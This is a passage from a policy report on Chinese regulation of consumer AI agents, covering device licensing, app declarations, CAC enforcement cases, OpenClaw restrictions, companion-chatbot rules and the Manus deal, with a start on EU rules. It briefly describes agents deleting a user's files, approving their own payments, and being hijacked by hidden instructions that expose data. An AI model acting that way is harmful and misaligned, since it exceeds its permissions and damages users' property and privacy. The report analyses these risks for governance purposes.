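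Phone makers must keep the device consistent with the version that obtained the licence. After a major change, they must report to MIIT and have the device tested as required. For over-the-air upgrades (updates sent to devices people already own), they must write a plan, have experts assess it, and seek opinions before offering the upgrade to users. 上海证券报 reports that companies send the plan to MIIT in advance and that it states the timing, the number and type of users, and the safety measures. It adds that some manufacturers used to release new functions before filing the paperwork.

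Reviewing updates may matter more than the initial test, because an agent's abilities can change completely after the sale. If an update let the NaviX Ultra's assistant approve its own payments, for instance, MIIT could intervene before anyone received it. But expert review takes time, and a security fix should not have to wait for the same procedure as a new shopping function.

Xinhua and 上海证券报 describe the rule on declarations differently. Xinhua's summary says the notice will "promote" declarations by app developers on whether they consent to calls from agents. 上海证券报 reports that developers must give authorisation by electronic signature, and that agents are strictly forbidden to force their way into apps without it. An agent may arguably keep using an app whose developer has declared nothing under Xinhua's version, but not under 上海证券报's. Since most small developers will probably never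 sign, which version is correct determines whether agents can use most of the app market.

Like the Implementation Opinions, the notice can't create a penalty of its own. MIIT can enforce it through the existing network access licence, which is based on the State Council's telecommunications regulations. MIIT can therefore put pressure on ZTE, which needs the licence to sell phones, but much less on an app developer who ignores the request for a declaration. ZTE could argue that refusing a licence over a missing signature adds a condition the regulations don't contain, but a phone maker that needs approval for next year's model would be reluctant to make that argument.

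The notice does not cover agents that people install on their own laptops, or a student's agent skill that clicks through a shop's website. If the student is not in business, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law may not apply to them either.

### Protection or a locked door?

MIIT presents the notice as a way to encourage innovation and protect users. Declarations can sometimes do both. A bank that refuses agents protects its customers from agents that follow hidden instructions or misread orders, and the customers can still use the app themselves. A clear refusal is also better than a sudden logout, because the agent can tell the user at once that it can't perform the task. A developer that accepts agents can open a proper interface, which exposes far less of the screen. Xiang Ligang, who chairs a technology industry alliance and spoke to 上海证券报, thinks the hardest problem is making agents reliable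 when app designs are countless and orders are vague. An interface with fixed functions would remove much of that problem.

Small companies may also gain from being able to let agents operate their apps. For example, a noodle shop with its own ordering app has little to lose from an agent that brings it customers.

A large app may be tempted to refuse for a different reason, to favor its own company's agent. Tencent's assistant, Xiaowei, needs no declaration from anyone to work inside WeChat. If Tencent refuses to let Doubao operate WeChat, a user who wants an agent to answer messages there will have to use Tencent's. Alibaba and Meituan could do the same in shopping and food delivery. Each refusal might look like an ordinary security decision, but together they would leave users with a separate agent for each large app instead of one that works across all of them. As Xinhua reports the rule,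 developers need only declare whether they agree and don't have to give a reason.

MIIT dealt with a similar problem in September 2021, when it told the large internet platforms to stop blocking links to one another's services. For years, WeChat users had been unable to open certain rivals' pages. A declaration that a company can refuse at will fits poorly with that policy. Links posed a smaller security problem than agents do, though, because opening a web page doesn't give another company control of the app.

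For someone who can't see the screen, an agent that taps and reads aloud may be the most practical way to use a phone. A developer that refuses agents to keep out fraudsters could shut that person out too. Any ban on unauthorised calls ought to exempt assistive use by people with disabilities, with limits on what the agent may send to a server.

The protective reading is convincing for payments, identity checks and messages sent in the user's name, where the harm is serious and the app's owner is often responsible for part of it. For looking up a delivery time or comparing prices, the second reading is closer to the truth, because the owner mostly protects its traffic. Asking developers for one answer about the whole app treats these functions alike. If developers declared access for each function, a bank could allow an agent to read a balance but not to move money. MIIT could also require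 developers that let their own agent use a function to open it to other agents that pass the same security tests. Tencent could still refuse unsafe agents, but it would have to apply the same standard to Xiaowei.

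## How have the rules been enforced?

Chinese authorities have acted against AI services many times since late 2025, mostly over missing labels, missing security assessments and harmful content. They usually start with a warning and an order to correct the violation. No penalty is publicly known against a personal agent, a cloud company that hosts one or a skill marketplace. The firmest restrictions on OpenClaw came from state bodies and banks, which told their staff not to install it. Three companies closed whole functions because of the Anthropomorphic Measures, a binding rule, without any announced penalty.

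| Tool | Date | Authority | Target | Rule | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal ban | March 2026 | State bodies and banks, as employers | OpenClaw on work devices | None published | Report it, uninstall it |
| Summons | 28 April 2026 | CAC and local offices | Three ByteDance products | Labelling measures, generative AI measures, Cybersecurity Law | Warning, order to correct, staff penalised |
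| Campaign | April to September 2026 | CAC and local offices | Websites, apps, chat characters, accounts | Several | Removal, closure |
| Public naming | 2 September 2026 | CAC | Four platforms with chat characters, names partly masked | Not stated | Warning, fine, delisting or closure for those that refuse to correct |
| Removal | Published 15 September 2026 | Cyberspace authority | A Sichuan company's AI mini-program | Labelling measures, deep synthesis rules, security assessment rules | Taken offline |
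| Order to correct | Published 15 September 2026 | Local cyberspace office | A Jiangsu reseller of model access | Generative AI measures, security assessment rules | Warning, order to correct |
| Fine | Published 15 September 2026 | Local cyberspace office | A Shanghai company's Windows program | Personal Information Protection Law | Fine, order to correct |
| Police warning | Published 25 November 2026 | Police in Fujian | Two companies | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law | Warning, order to correct |

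### Warnings, orders and fines

The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, and on 25 November the CAC acted against a batch of apps for violating them. The faults listed in Bird & Bird's *China TMT* included missing visible labels, exported files without labels, and platforms' failure to check uploads for hidden labels. The CAC summoned the operators, set deadlines for correction and took apps off the market. It concluded another group of labelling cases on 12 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026).

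The best-known case followed on 28 April and concerned three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the image and video generator Jimeng, and Maoxiang, an app for creating and chatting with virtual characters. Jiang's *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026) reports that the CAC summoned the operators after inspections. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling measures, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that the authorities also penalised the individuals responsible. The statement gave no details, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026), so it is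 unclear whether anyone paid a fine.

Regulators and platforms have also penalized users. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, records the removal of 98,000 social media accounts by early May. In July the CAC confirmed that short-video platforms had taken further action over labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures* (2026).

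The CAC published a batch of cybersecurity and data cases on 15 September. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) discusses four of them, two of which concern AI services. In one, a Sichuan company ran a WeChat mini-program for AI chat and image generation without adding visible or hidden labels or completing a security assessment. The regulator ordered the mini-program offline. HexCode mentions no action against WeChat, which distributed it.

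A Jiangsu company ran two websites that passed users' questions to several other companies' models. It too had no security assessment. The local cyberspace office issued a warning, ordered it to correct the omission and imposed measures on the staff responsible. A host that includes a model in the monthly price of an agent is in a similar position, because it also offers the public a service built on models it didn't train.

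In both cases the authorities cited the assessment rules for services that meet the public-opinion test. The Jiangsu case involved a website that answers one person's questions and gives users no way to address the public, so it is better evidence than lawyers' accounts of unnamed inspections that officials read the test broadly. HexCode cautions, though, that the case doesn't mean every product that calls a model needs an assessment.

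The other two cases concern personal data, and both ended in fines, though HexCode gives no amounts. In the first, a property company in Chongqing collected more than 5,000 face records for marketing without separate consent. The second, which is closer to agents, involved a Shanghai company's Windows program. Since 2022 it had collected more data than it needed, including device configurations and usage times, and had sent this and users' registration details abroad without the required assessment. HexCode notes that PC programs therefore face the same checks as phone apps. Desktop agents such as Tencent's WorkBuddy handle far more revealing information than a device's configuration, so their sellers are more likely to be fined under data protection rules than under the AI rules.

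Losing a product, as the Sichuan company did, can be a heavier sanction than a fine. Police often don't fine a first offence. 新华网's *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026) describes two cases from Fujian. A company in Ningde had such weak security management that unauthorised people might have reached its core equipment, and one in Xiamen had put a warehouse system into use with an access flaw and without a risk assessment. The police could have fined the Ningde company up to 50,000 yuan and the Xiamen company up to 500,000 yuan, but they gave each a warning and a deadline for correction.

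### Campaigns, removals and public naming

Most of the large enforcement figures come from campaigns lasting a few months, in which the CAC sets targets and local offices and platforms act on them. The 2026 campaign against AI misuse began in April. Its targets included disinformation, harm to minors, low-grade content and model registration, according to the government website gov.cn.

According to the CAC's notice of 6 July 2026, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase, removed over 6 million items, and acted against 26,000 accounts. They also took down more than 1,300 AI goods and nine open-source datasets. A similar campaign dealt with more than 3,500 products between April and June 2025, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

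The increase is weak evidence about personal agents, because "agents" in these totals translates the ambiguous term *zhinengti*. Shanghai accounts for many of them. MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) reports that between 13 May and 26 June the city's regulator had 17 large platforms review themselves, and that more than 14,000 agents went offline. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of agents on the AI company MiniMax's platform that facilitated sports gambling, and also mentions fake official agents, vulgar role-play and agents that collected personal information without permission. Some of the last group may have had real tools, but most of these descriptions fit chat characters.

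Shanghai's total is also suspiciously close to the national one. If the CAC's 14,000 products included Shanghai's 14,000 agents, the other provinces would have contributed almost nothing, although Beijing reported removing a batch of apps. The two offices probably counted different things, so adding the figures together or calculating Shanghai's share from them would be unreliable.

The figures in the CAC's notice of 2 September 2026 (5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps) cover only the second phase of the campaign, since the first phase alone had removed over 6 million items. Xinhua's English report, *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), lists platforms that host "AI agents" among those penalised. The Chinese notice gives four partly masked names, such as "N\*\*t", and says the agents' cover images, profiles or dialogue contained pornographic or other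 material harmful to minors. Platforms that refused to correct this faced a warning, a fine, delisting or closure, but the notice doesn't specify which platform received which penalty.

The CAC reported sanctions against accounts on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin for promoting AI programs that run social media accounts in place of a person, post comments and produce large amounts of similar text. It treated this as organised manipulation of online discussion, but reported no sanctions against the programs' makers. A personal agent that posts for its user could post in the same way on a smaller scale, so sellers have reason to limit bulk posting.

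App stores took part in both phases. Huawei's store began checking generative AI apps for filings and labels, and Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo later retested apps they already offered. App stores can therefore keep an unfiled agent off most Chinese phones without any official decision that the seller could contest.

### No known case against an agent, a host or a skill marketplace

A search of the CAC's campaign notices, HexCode's account of its September cases and news reports of police penalties over OpenClaw found no sanction against a task agent, its host or a skill marketplace. The search did not cover MIIT's notices on apps or look specifically for penalties against skill stores, so it may have missed a case.

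By mid-September, the police ministry's 2026 operation had produced 38,000 administrative cases over neglected duties to protect networks, data or personal information, and the police had publicly named 652 mobile apps for improper data collection. 扬子晚报's *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026) reproduces the ministry's examples. The first eight involve no agent, but the facts of three could easily arise with one.

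In Wuhu, an organisation had left a router's management port open to the internet, and malware took control of the router. The police ordered the organisation to fix the problem but reported no fine, as quick action had prevented serious harm. Many OpenClaw installations left their control pages exposed in the same way. In Yibin, an intruder planted a hidden administrator account on a tourism company's cloud server and exported its ticketing data in bulk. The police penalised the tourism company, and the account mentions no action against the cloud provider. Hosts prefer this division of responsibility because it makes the customer answer for what runs on a rented server. The case is weaker evidence of how the police would treat software supplied in a host's own template, since nothing suggests that the provider had installed the vulnerable software in Yibin.

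The third case began when someone in Kunming reported that their home server had become unusable. The police traced the attack to someone named Liu, who had learned of a serious flaw in that brand of server and collected the addresses of many others. They treated Liu as the offender and the owner as the victim. A family whose self-run agent was attacked could reasonably expect to be treated as victims too, as long as nobody in the family had attacked anyone else.

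### Restrictions on OpenClaw at work

In the second week of March 2026, Bloomberg reported that state agencies, state-owned companies and banks had received warnings against installing OpenClaw on office devices. heise's *AI bot hype in China* summarises the instructions, which people who had seen them described to Bloomberg. Staff who already used the software at work had to tell a superior and, if necessary, uninstall it. Some employees faced a complete ban, which may have extended to relatives of military personnel.

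The notices are unpublished, so it's unclear which body issued each one or under what rule. heise attributes the advice to CNCERT, and Tom's Hardware attributes the warning to the central government. The strictest instructions resemble an employer's orders to staff more than a regulator's penalty, and a bank clerk who ignored one would presumably face discipline at work. The reported extension to soldiers' relatives doesn't fit that comparison, because relatives aren't employees, but armed forces everywhere place unusual demands on the people around them.

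There was no general ban, although some headlines suggested one. Cloud companies continued to sell hosted installations, and Shenzhen's Longgang district was consulting on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for OpenClaw projects. The central bank asked for AI in finance to be "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly". MIIT's vulnerability database listed practices to avoid, including using unofficial copies of OpenClaw, using administrator accounts, installing skills that ask for passwords and switching off logs. Private users could ignore all of this advice without penalty. Investors still took the warnings seriously, and Chinese technology shares fell.

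The workplace limits are sensible because an agent with a clerk's access can expose thousands of customers' records, and the clerk can't accept that risk on the customers' behalf. The limits did little for a family running OpenClaw on a laptop.

### The Anthropomorphic Measures as a test of a binding rule

Consumer agents had no binding rule of their own in 2026, so the nearest test is the rule on human-like emotional services, which took effect on 15 July. It applies only to services that do all three of the following: imitate human personality, thinking and communication style, provide continuous emotional interaction, and serve the public in mainland China.

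The December 2025 draft covered all human-like AI, and Concordia AI describes the narrower final text as easier on industry. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research fall outside the rule if they involve no continuous emotional interaction. This list is more a reassurance than a real exemption, since the definition never covered services without such interaction. A desktop agent that remembers its user's habits and offers comfort after a bad week would be a borderline case.

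Providers covered by the rule must not flatter users excessively, encourage dependence or use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions. The ban on manipulation would matter most for an agent that acts as a friend and also shops. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. According to 崔爽's July article, platforms must also recognise users in extreme distress or facing major financial loss and step in where necessary. The rule also provides for algorithm filing and security assessments (郭倩, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*).

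A service with 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must send its assessment to the provincial cyberspace office, according to 张文嘉 (2026) in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！*. Other circumstances can also trigger this duty. These thresholds are easier to apply than the public-opinion test because a company can count its users. But they help only once a company knows that its service is emotional, which the rule defines less clearly. Every large Chinese chatbot far exceeds both numbers, while a small companion app could stay below them for some time.

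### Why three companies closed their chat characters

Tencent removed the user-made characters from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. Doubao told users on 3 July that its agent feature would close on 15 July. The next morning, Qwen said it would close its "humanlike interactive agents" and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. Chen (2026) reports these details in *Are we human?*, except for Tencent's date, which comes from 宋欣悦 and 温沐夏.

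The closures went further than the rule required. Doubao and Qwen had both offered characters made by the company and by users, and people had set them up as tutors and assistants as well as companions. A tutor that only explains algebra is outside the rule, but it was shut down too. Users who had talked to one character for a long time objected, and *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports protests over lost chat histories. Doubao let users view and export their data until 15 October, while Qwen users lost access to their characters' settings and past conversations at the shutdown.

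Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason and did not mention the law. Analysts gave both legal and commercial reasons. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator quoted by Ma and Zhang, cites compliance and the wish to spend less on businesses with limited commercial prospects. Xue Jun, the Peking University professor, blames compliance costs and legal uncertainty, and adds that supervision is hard because these conversations are private and one-to-one. 宋欣悦 and 温沐夏 note that in late June Doubao had introduced paid functions for office work and other complex tasks.

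The timing is strong evidence for the legal explanation. Weak revenue alone probably wouldn't have led three rivals to close similar functions within sixteen days around the date of a new rule, and Qwen's notice used the rule's vocabulary. But the law didn't require them to close these functions. It permits companion services for adults, companies of this size can afford an assessment, and the CAC counted one newly filed service with anthropomorphic interaction in its November announcement. Most likely, the rule made the characters expensive and risky to keep, and they earned too little to justify it.

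The spring campaign probably also contributed. By the end of June, ByteDance had been publicly sanctioned over Maoxiang, and platforms in Shanghai had taken down thousands of user-made characters. A platform that lets millions of people publish characters is responsible for each one, and has to check them again with every campaign. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a state-run institute whom 崔爽 interviewed, expected the rule to lead to stricter review before publication, and compared it to a guardrail rather than a brake. But the rule did hold back the three largest chatbots, at least at first.

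Task agents are less exposed to this kind of withdrawal, because companies now charge for them and have more to lose by closing them.

### Pressure without a public record

Much enforcement takes place in meetings. MLex's *Shanghai tightens oversight of AI platforms in national crackdown* (2026) reports that on 15 May Shanghai's regulator announced it had met 17 platforms, including app stores and open-source communities, and told them to review and correct themselves. The companies that reported improvements included Xiaohongshu, MiniMax and the shopping platform Pinduoduo. Less than four weeks later Xiaohongshu published its rules for uploading skills. The meeting or CNCERT's notice on harmful skills the day before may have prompted the rules, or the company may have planned them anyway. Neither the regulator nor Xiaohongshu has published anything that would show which explanation is right.

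Other provinces work in a similar way. Zhejiang's cyberspace office gave important platforms individual compliance advice, and Guangdong's office pressed several apps to correct problems one by one. When a company changes a default setting after such a conversation, or quietly abandons a feature before launch, no penalty decision results. Counts of removals also leave out features abandoned before launch.

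The authorities publish only selected "typical cases" as a warning to others. They often withhold companies' names and rarely state the size of a fine. The police ministry published ten examples from 38,000 cases. The lack of a published penalty against a hosted agent is therefore weak evidence that none exists. A city's police could have ordered a cloud company to close an open port in its OpenClaw template without the public finding out.

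## What incentives shape Chinese enforcement?

Most Chinese bodies that could act against a personal agent also want people to use agents. The central government has set adoption targets, district governments pay companies to help reach them, and cloud firms earn money from each task an agent performs. Security agencies have the strongest reasons for caution, but they worry mainly about state data and foreign software.

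### The adoption targets

The targets come from the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the programme that the Implementation Opinions carry out. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The programme doesn't define penetration, and devices and agents share one figure, so a person who buys a new phone and never uses its agent might count. Officials could therefore reach the target even if few people give an agent access to their mailbox.

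The figures still matter because the State Council addressed them to every ministry and province. An official who takes a popular agent off the market makes it harder to meet a target that superiors have published, while nobody has published a target for reducing lost files.

In the programme, the State Council also calls for "Agent as a Service" and for better systems of trial and error and fault tolerance when organisations apply AI. That probably means tolerance for failed pilot projects, and it gives a company no defence if its agent erases a user's files. The same part also asks for better security assessment and filing, so the State Council intended some supervision alongside growth.

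### Local subsidies

In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counts six districts that published draft support packages for OpenClaw within one week of March 2026. Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026) describes another draft package, for agents in general. Many of the packages target "one-person companies", businesses in which one founder uses AI in place of staff.

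| District | Date in 2026 | Largest single sum | Also offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 7 March, draft | 10 million yuan, as equity | Free installation points for OpenClaw |
| Wuxi High-Tech Zone | 9 March, draft | 5 million yuan | Up to three years of rent-free offices |
| Longhua, Shenzhen | 10 March, draft | 20 million yuan | Support for computing and talent |
| Hefei High-Tech Zone | Early March, draft | 10 million yuan in computing vouchers | Vouchers for models and training text |
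| Haizhu, Guangzhou | 24 June, trial measures | 5 million yuan | Up to 1 million yuan for a first generative AI filing |

The Wuxi figures come from *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026), and the Hefei figures come from China Securities Journal (2026). Cheng argues that the districts, which used to compete for firms and jobs, now compete to host the most running agents and use the most computing power.

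Under Longgang District's draft *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026), the district would pay up to 40 percent of what a company spends on an OpenClaw system, and up to 2 million yuan to developers who, among other things, publish skills for local industries on trading platforms. None of the draft's ten points sets a security requirement, although MIIT's database had carried a warning about OpenClaw a month earlier. Wuxi at least proposed exploring a compliance service centre. Longgang's draft leaves the starting date blank, so these sums are proposed amounts rather than actual spending.

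Local subsidies can also reward compliance. Yangcheng Evening News' *单项扶持最高500万元！广州海珠出台人工智能OPC创新发展措施* (2026) reports that Haizhu pays up to 1 million yuan for a company's first generative AI filing and up to 200,000 yuan for an algorithm filing. A revised draft of Longgang's general AI measures offers up to 500,000 yuan for each model that passes the national filing. These payments give small companies a reason to register early. But filing mostly concerns content, so a company can receive the money even if its agent deletes files without asking. Haizhu also covers up to half of some agent developers' computing costs, in three tiers that rise with the amount of text their models process. As the newspaper describes it, the size of the payment doesn't depend on the quality of the agents' work.

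Some officials began using AI agents themselves. According to Shenzhen Government Online, the city's Futian district deployed a "Government Lobster" on the government's external network, behind its existing cloud security. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* reports that thousands attended an OpenClaw training session run by a research centre under the city's health commission. Meanwhile, an account tied to the state secrets administration urged government agencies to use extreme caution, according to Global Times. A system the government secures itself is easier to reconcile with that warning than a clerk's private installation, but Futian's adoption still ran counter to the secrecy officials' advice.

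### What hosts and model companies earn

The model reprocesses the accumulated text at each step of an agent's task, so an agent's user buys far more computing power than someone who only chats. This is why companies that sell models or servers adopted a free foreign program so eagerly. ByteDance's cloud company, for instance, sold a hosted version called ArkClaw that works with ByteDance's office app, Feishu. Li Tian, quoted in China Securities Journal, thinks the larger gain will come from becoming the next application platform, a position that will go to whoever controls where users enter tasks, which tools agents can use and what permissions they have.

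Investors agreed for a while, and the market value of related Chinese companies rose by more than $100 billion in early March, according to ForkLog, citing Bloomberg.

Hosts that bill by use have less reason to make agents careful, because they earn as much from a failed task as from a successful one, and more when an agent keeps repeating a mistake. High bills can drive users away, though, and the cost of model use was one reason people abandoned OpenClaw. The big companies also influence how the state regulates them, because they help draft the standards and write the industry pacts. They have little need to lobby against binding rules while ministries and district governments want the same growth they do.

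### What the security agencies fear

The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) quotes a researcher who calls OpenClaw's design a "lethal trifecta" because the agent can access private data, communicate with outside systems and read content from strangers. The Ministry of State Security warned in its March manual that an attacker who compromised the agent could take over the device and steal data, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026).

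An AI agent poses the same risk on a government clerk's computer as on a family's laptop, but only the clerk received an order. Intelligence and secrecy officials are held responsible when a government file leaks, and they will probably never hear about a family's leaked photographs.

Foreign software is another concern, and the state has little direct control over it because it can't order the OpenClaw project to fix anything. The Implementation Opinions favour domestic operating systems and open-source chips, which Geopolitechs takes to mean that China doesn't want its next AI infrastructure to depend entirely on foreign technology. Subsidies for Chinese hosts and warnings about self-run OpenClaw both push users towards agents on servers that Chinese companies run, so the two are less contradictory than they look. Longgang's draft doesn't quite fit Geopolitechs' reading, because it would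 also reward developers who contribute code to international open-source projects.

### The Manus decision

The government's strongest known action involving an agent company was over ownership. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, a hosted agent that browses the web and writes reports, in March 2025. That summer it rebranded as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. In December Meta announced that it was buying the business for more than $2 billion, and that the business would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop offering its service in China.

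On 27 April 2026, the foreign investment review office of China's planning commission prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Its one-line statement gave no reasons (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law". Money had already changed hands and Manus's staff had joined Meta, according to Quartz (2026). During the review, the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country (NTU, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus*, 2026).

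The legal basis was a set of 2021 measures on security reviews of foreign investment. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that a foreign buyer must file before it gains control of a Chinese business in an important sector, such as key technologies or internet services. "Control" includes material influence over the company's staff or technology. If the authorities prohibit a deal, they can make the parties undo it. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks they looked past the Singapore address to where the technology, founders and data came from. Zhou also lists controls on exporting technology and reluctance to strengthen an American rival as likely reasons for the decision. These are inferences, since the commission never explained its decision.

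The parties complied. In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the purchase and gave them until 23 August to copy it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The company resumed independent operations around the start of September. In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Tencent, an earlier investor, took part.

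Zhou attributes Manus's value to its algorithms, system architecture and method of coordinating several models, so the asset was largely a harness and the people who could build one. China's AI rules impose no duties on harness developers as such, but the investment review still covered Manus, whose main product was a harness. This is good evidence that officials think agent technology is worth keeping in Chinese hands.

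The Manus case is weaker evidence that Chinese authorities single out agents. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that agencies told Moonshot AI and StepFun, which are best known for their models, to refuse American investment without prior clearance, and that ByteDance faces similar limits. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the case the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. That may be only because Manus's owners were the first to sell such a prominent company to a major American company. The review also did not consider how Manus treated its users, so it is not evidence of how strictly China would regulate the product.

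### Development first, rules later?

Geopolitechs describes China's approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way". If that explains enforcement, we would expect regulators to rely on voluntary texts while a product is new, punish lightly, and write binding rules once they know which harms are common. Much of the record fits this pattern. The Implementation Opinions leave office agents largely to companies' self-assessment, and no penalty against a personal agent is publicly known.

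Officials may also think they can wait. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or switch it off. Those limits would stop an agent that tried to acquire resources for itself, but they do little to protect a user whose agent deletes a folder, which takes one permitted command and almost no computing power.

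The main problem with explaining enforcement by a general preference for development is that the government treated chat characters and personal agents very differently, though both were new and it wanted both. The State Council's 2025 programme encouraged applications for "efficiency enhancement" and for "companionship" in the same sentence. Less than eight months later, the government had issued a binding rule for companionship, the Anthropomorphic Measures, but only a policy opinion for personal agents, which belong to the efficiency group.

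### Strict on content and secrets, lenient on consumer harm?

A second explanation is that officials act firmly when a product threatens public order, minors' morals or state data, and leave private losses to private lawsuits. This would explain why they treat companions and task agents differently, since companions raise questions about what people read and feel that a task agent's mistake, such as misfiling an invoice, does not. It also fits the labelling cases, the removal of chat characters and the instructions to state employees about OpenClaw. The pattern is unsurprising because the CAC's main job is regulating online content.

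Chinese regulators do protect consumers, but mostly against harms that an existing law describes and an inspector can find. For example, they have fined companies and publicly named apps over consumers' personal data. Anyone can install an app and see within an hour that a label is missing or a permission is excessive, but an inspector will probably not catch an agent that misreads one order in a thousand.

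The lack of penalties may therefore reflect missing rules and evidence more than indifference. If the authorities only issued advice after a large failure, such as a faulty update that erased thousands of customers' folders, indifference would be the better explanation.

### Rival agencies?

If agencies were competing for control of AI agents, they would issue overlapping or contradictory instructions and hurry to extend their own powers. There is overlap, since at least five central bodies issued warnings or guidance on OpenClaw in February and March 2026. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) describes the central technical bodies as trying to cool a frenzy that local governments had joined.

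But the "six dos and six don'ts" from MIIT's database, summarised in Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), largely match the other guides' recommendations. Three agencies also issued the Implementation Opinions jointly, which would have been difficult if they had been rivals with conflicting plans.

The tension is clearer within single agencies. MIIT warned about OpenClaw in February and March, then in June joined six other ministries in a plan to cultivate one-person AI companies, according to Securities Daily's *增量政策力挺人工智能一人公司* (2026). The districts weren't defying Beijing, since the central government had never banned private use and Longgang presented its subsidies as part of the national "AI plus" policy.

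The division of powers among Chinese regulators explains their enforcement better than rivalry between them does. MIIT can refuse to license a phone, the police can inspect a network, and the CAC can impose penalties for unlabelled pictures or missing filings. Each has acted where it already had enforcement powers. A hosted agent with careless default settings falls partly under all three, so each can reasonably expect another to deal with it.

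Of these explanations, the one based on content and secrets best accounts for where officials have acted, if it also allows for data protection. The growth targets help explain why they have been slow to write binding rules for task agents. A first public penalty against a personal agent would therefore most likely concern leaked personal data, a missing filing or unlawful content, and would be much less likely to concern a user's lost work.

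## How do the EU and the United States govern the same products?

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse do much the same things as the agents that Tencent and Alibaba offer. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, sometimes without being asked. OpenAI opened it to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

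Neither the EU nor the United States has a law specifically for consumer AI agents. Unlike China, neither requires a company to file an ordinary agent with an authority before launch. The EU applies several detailed laws, each covering one part of the product. US federal law relies mainly on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business conduct, and the states add their own laws.

### The EU's laws and their dates

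An amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), a few days before many of the Act's duties were due to start. The amendment postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems but left the transparency duties in place, with a short grace period for older products.

| Rule | Applies from | Part of the agent it covers |
|---|---|---|
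| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 | Personal data the agent reads |
| Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | Marketplaces and hosts that carry other people's content |
| AI Act, transparency | 2 August 2026 | What the agent discloses to people |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| AI Act, marking of output, older products | 2 December 2026 | Text, pictures, sound and video |
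| New Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Compensation for defects |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Uses such as recruitment |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Secure design and updates |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2028 | Safety parts of machines and devices |

The product liability rules are a directive, so each member state has to pass its own version, and the details will differ. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation, according to White & Case.

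### Case A in the EU

The postponement makes little difference to someone with an ordinary personal agent. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow human oversight, two safeguards that the consultant's agent lacked when it erased thirty client reports. But the high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. Tidying folders isn't on it, so the seller of an agent that does this won't have to provide these safeguards even after December 2027.

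The transparency duties in Article 50 already apply. Providers must design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The guidelines mention agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts and buy things. If an agent emails the consultant's client, the client should learn that software wrote the message. China's labelling measures don't clearly require this disclosure.

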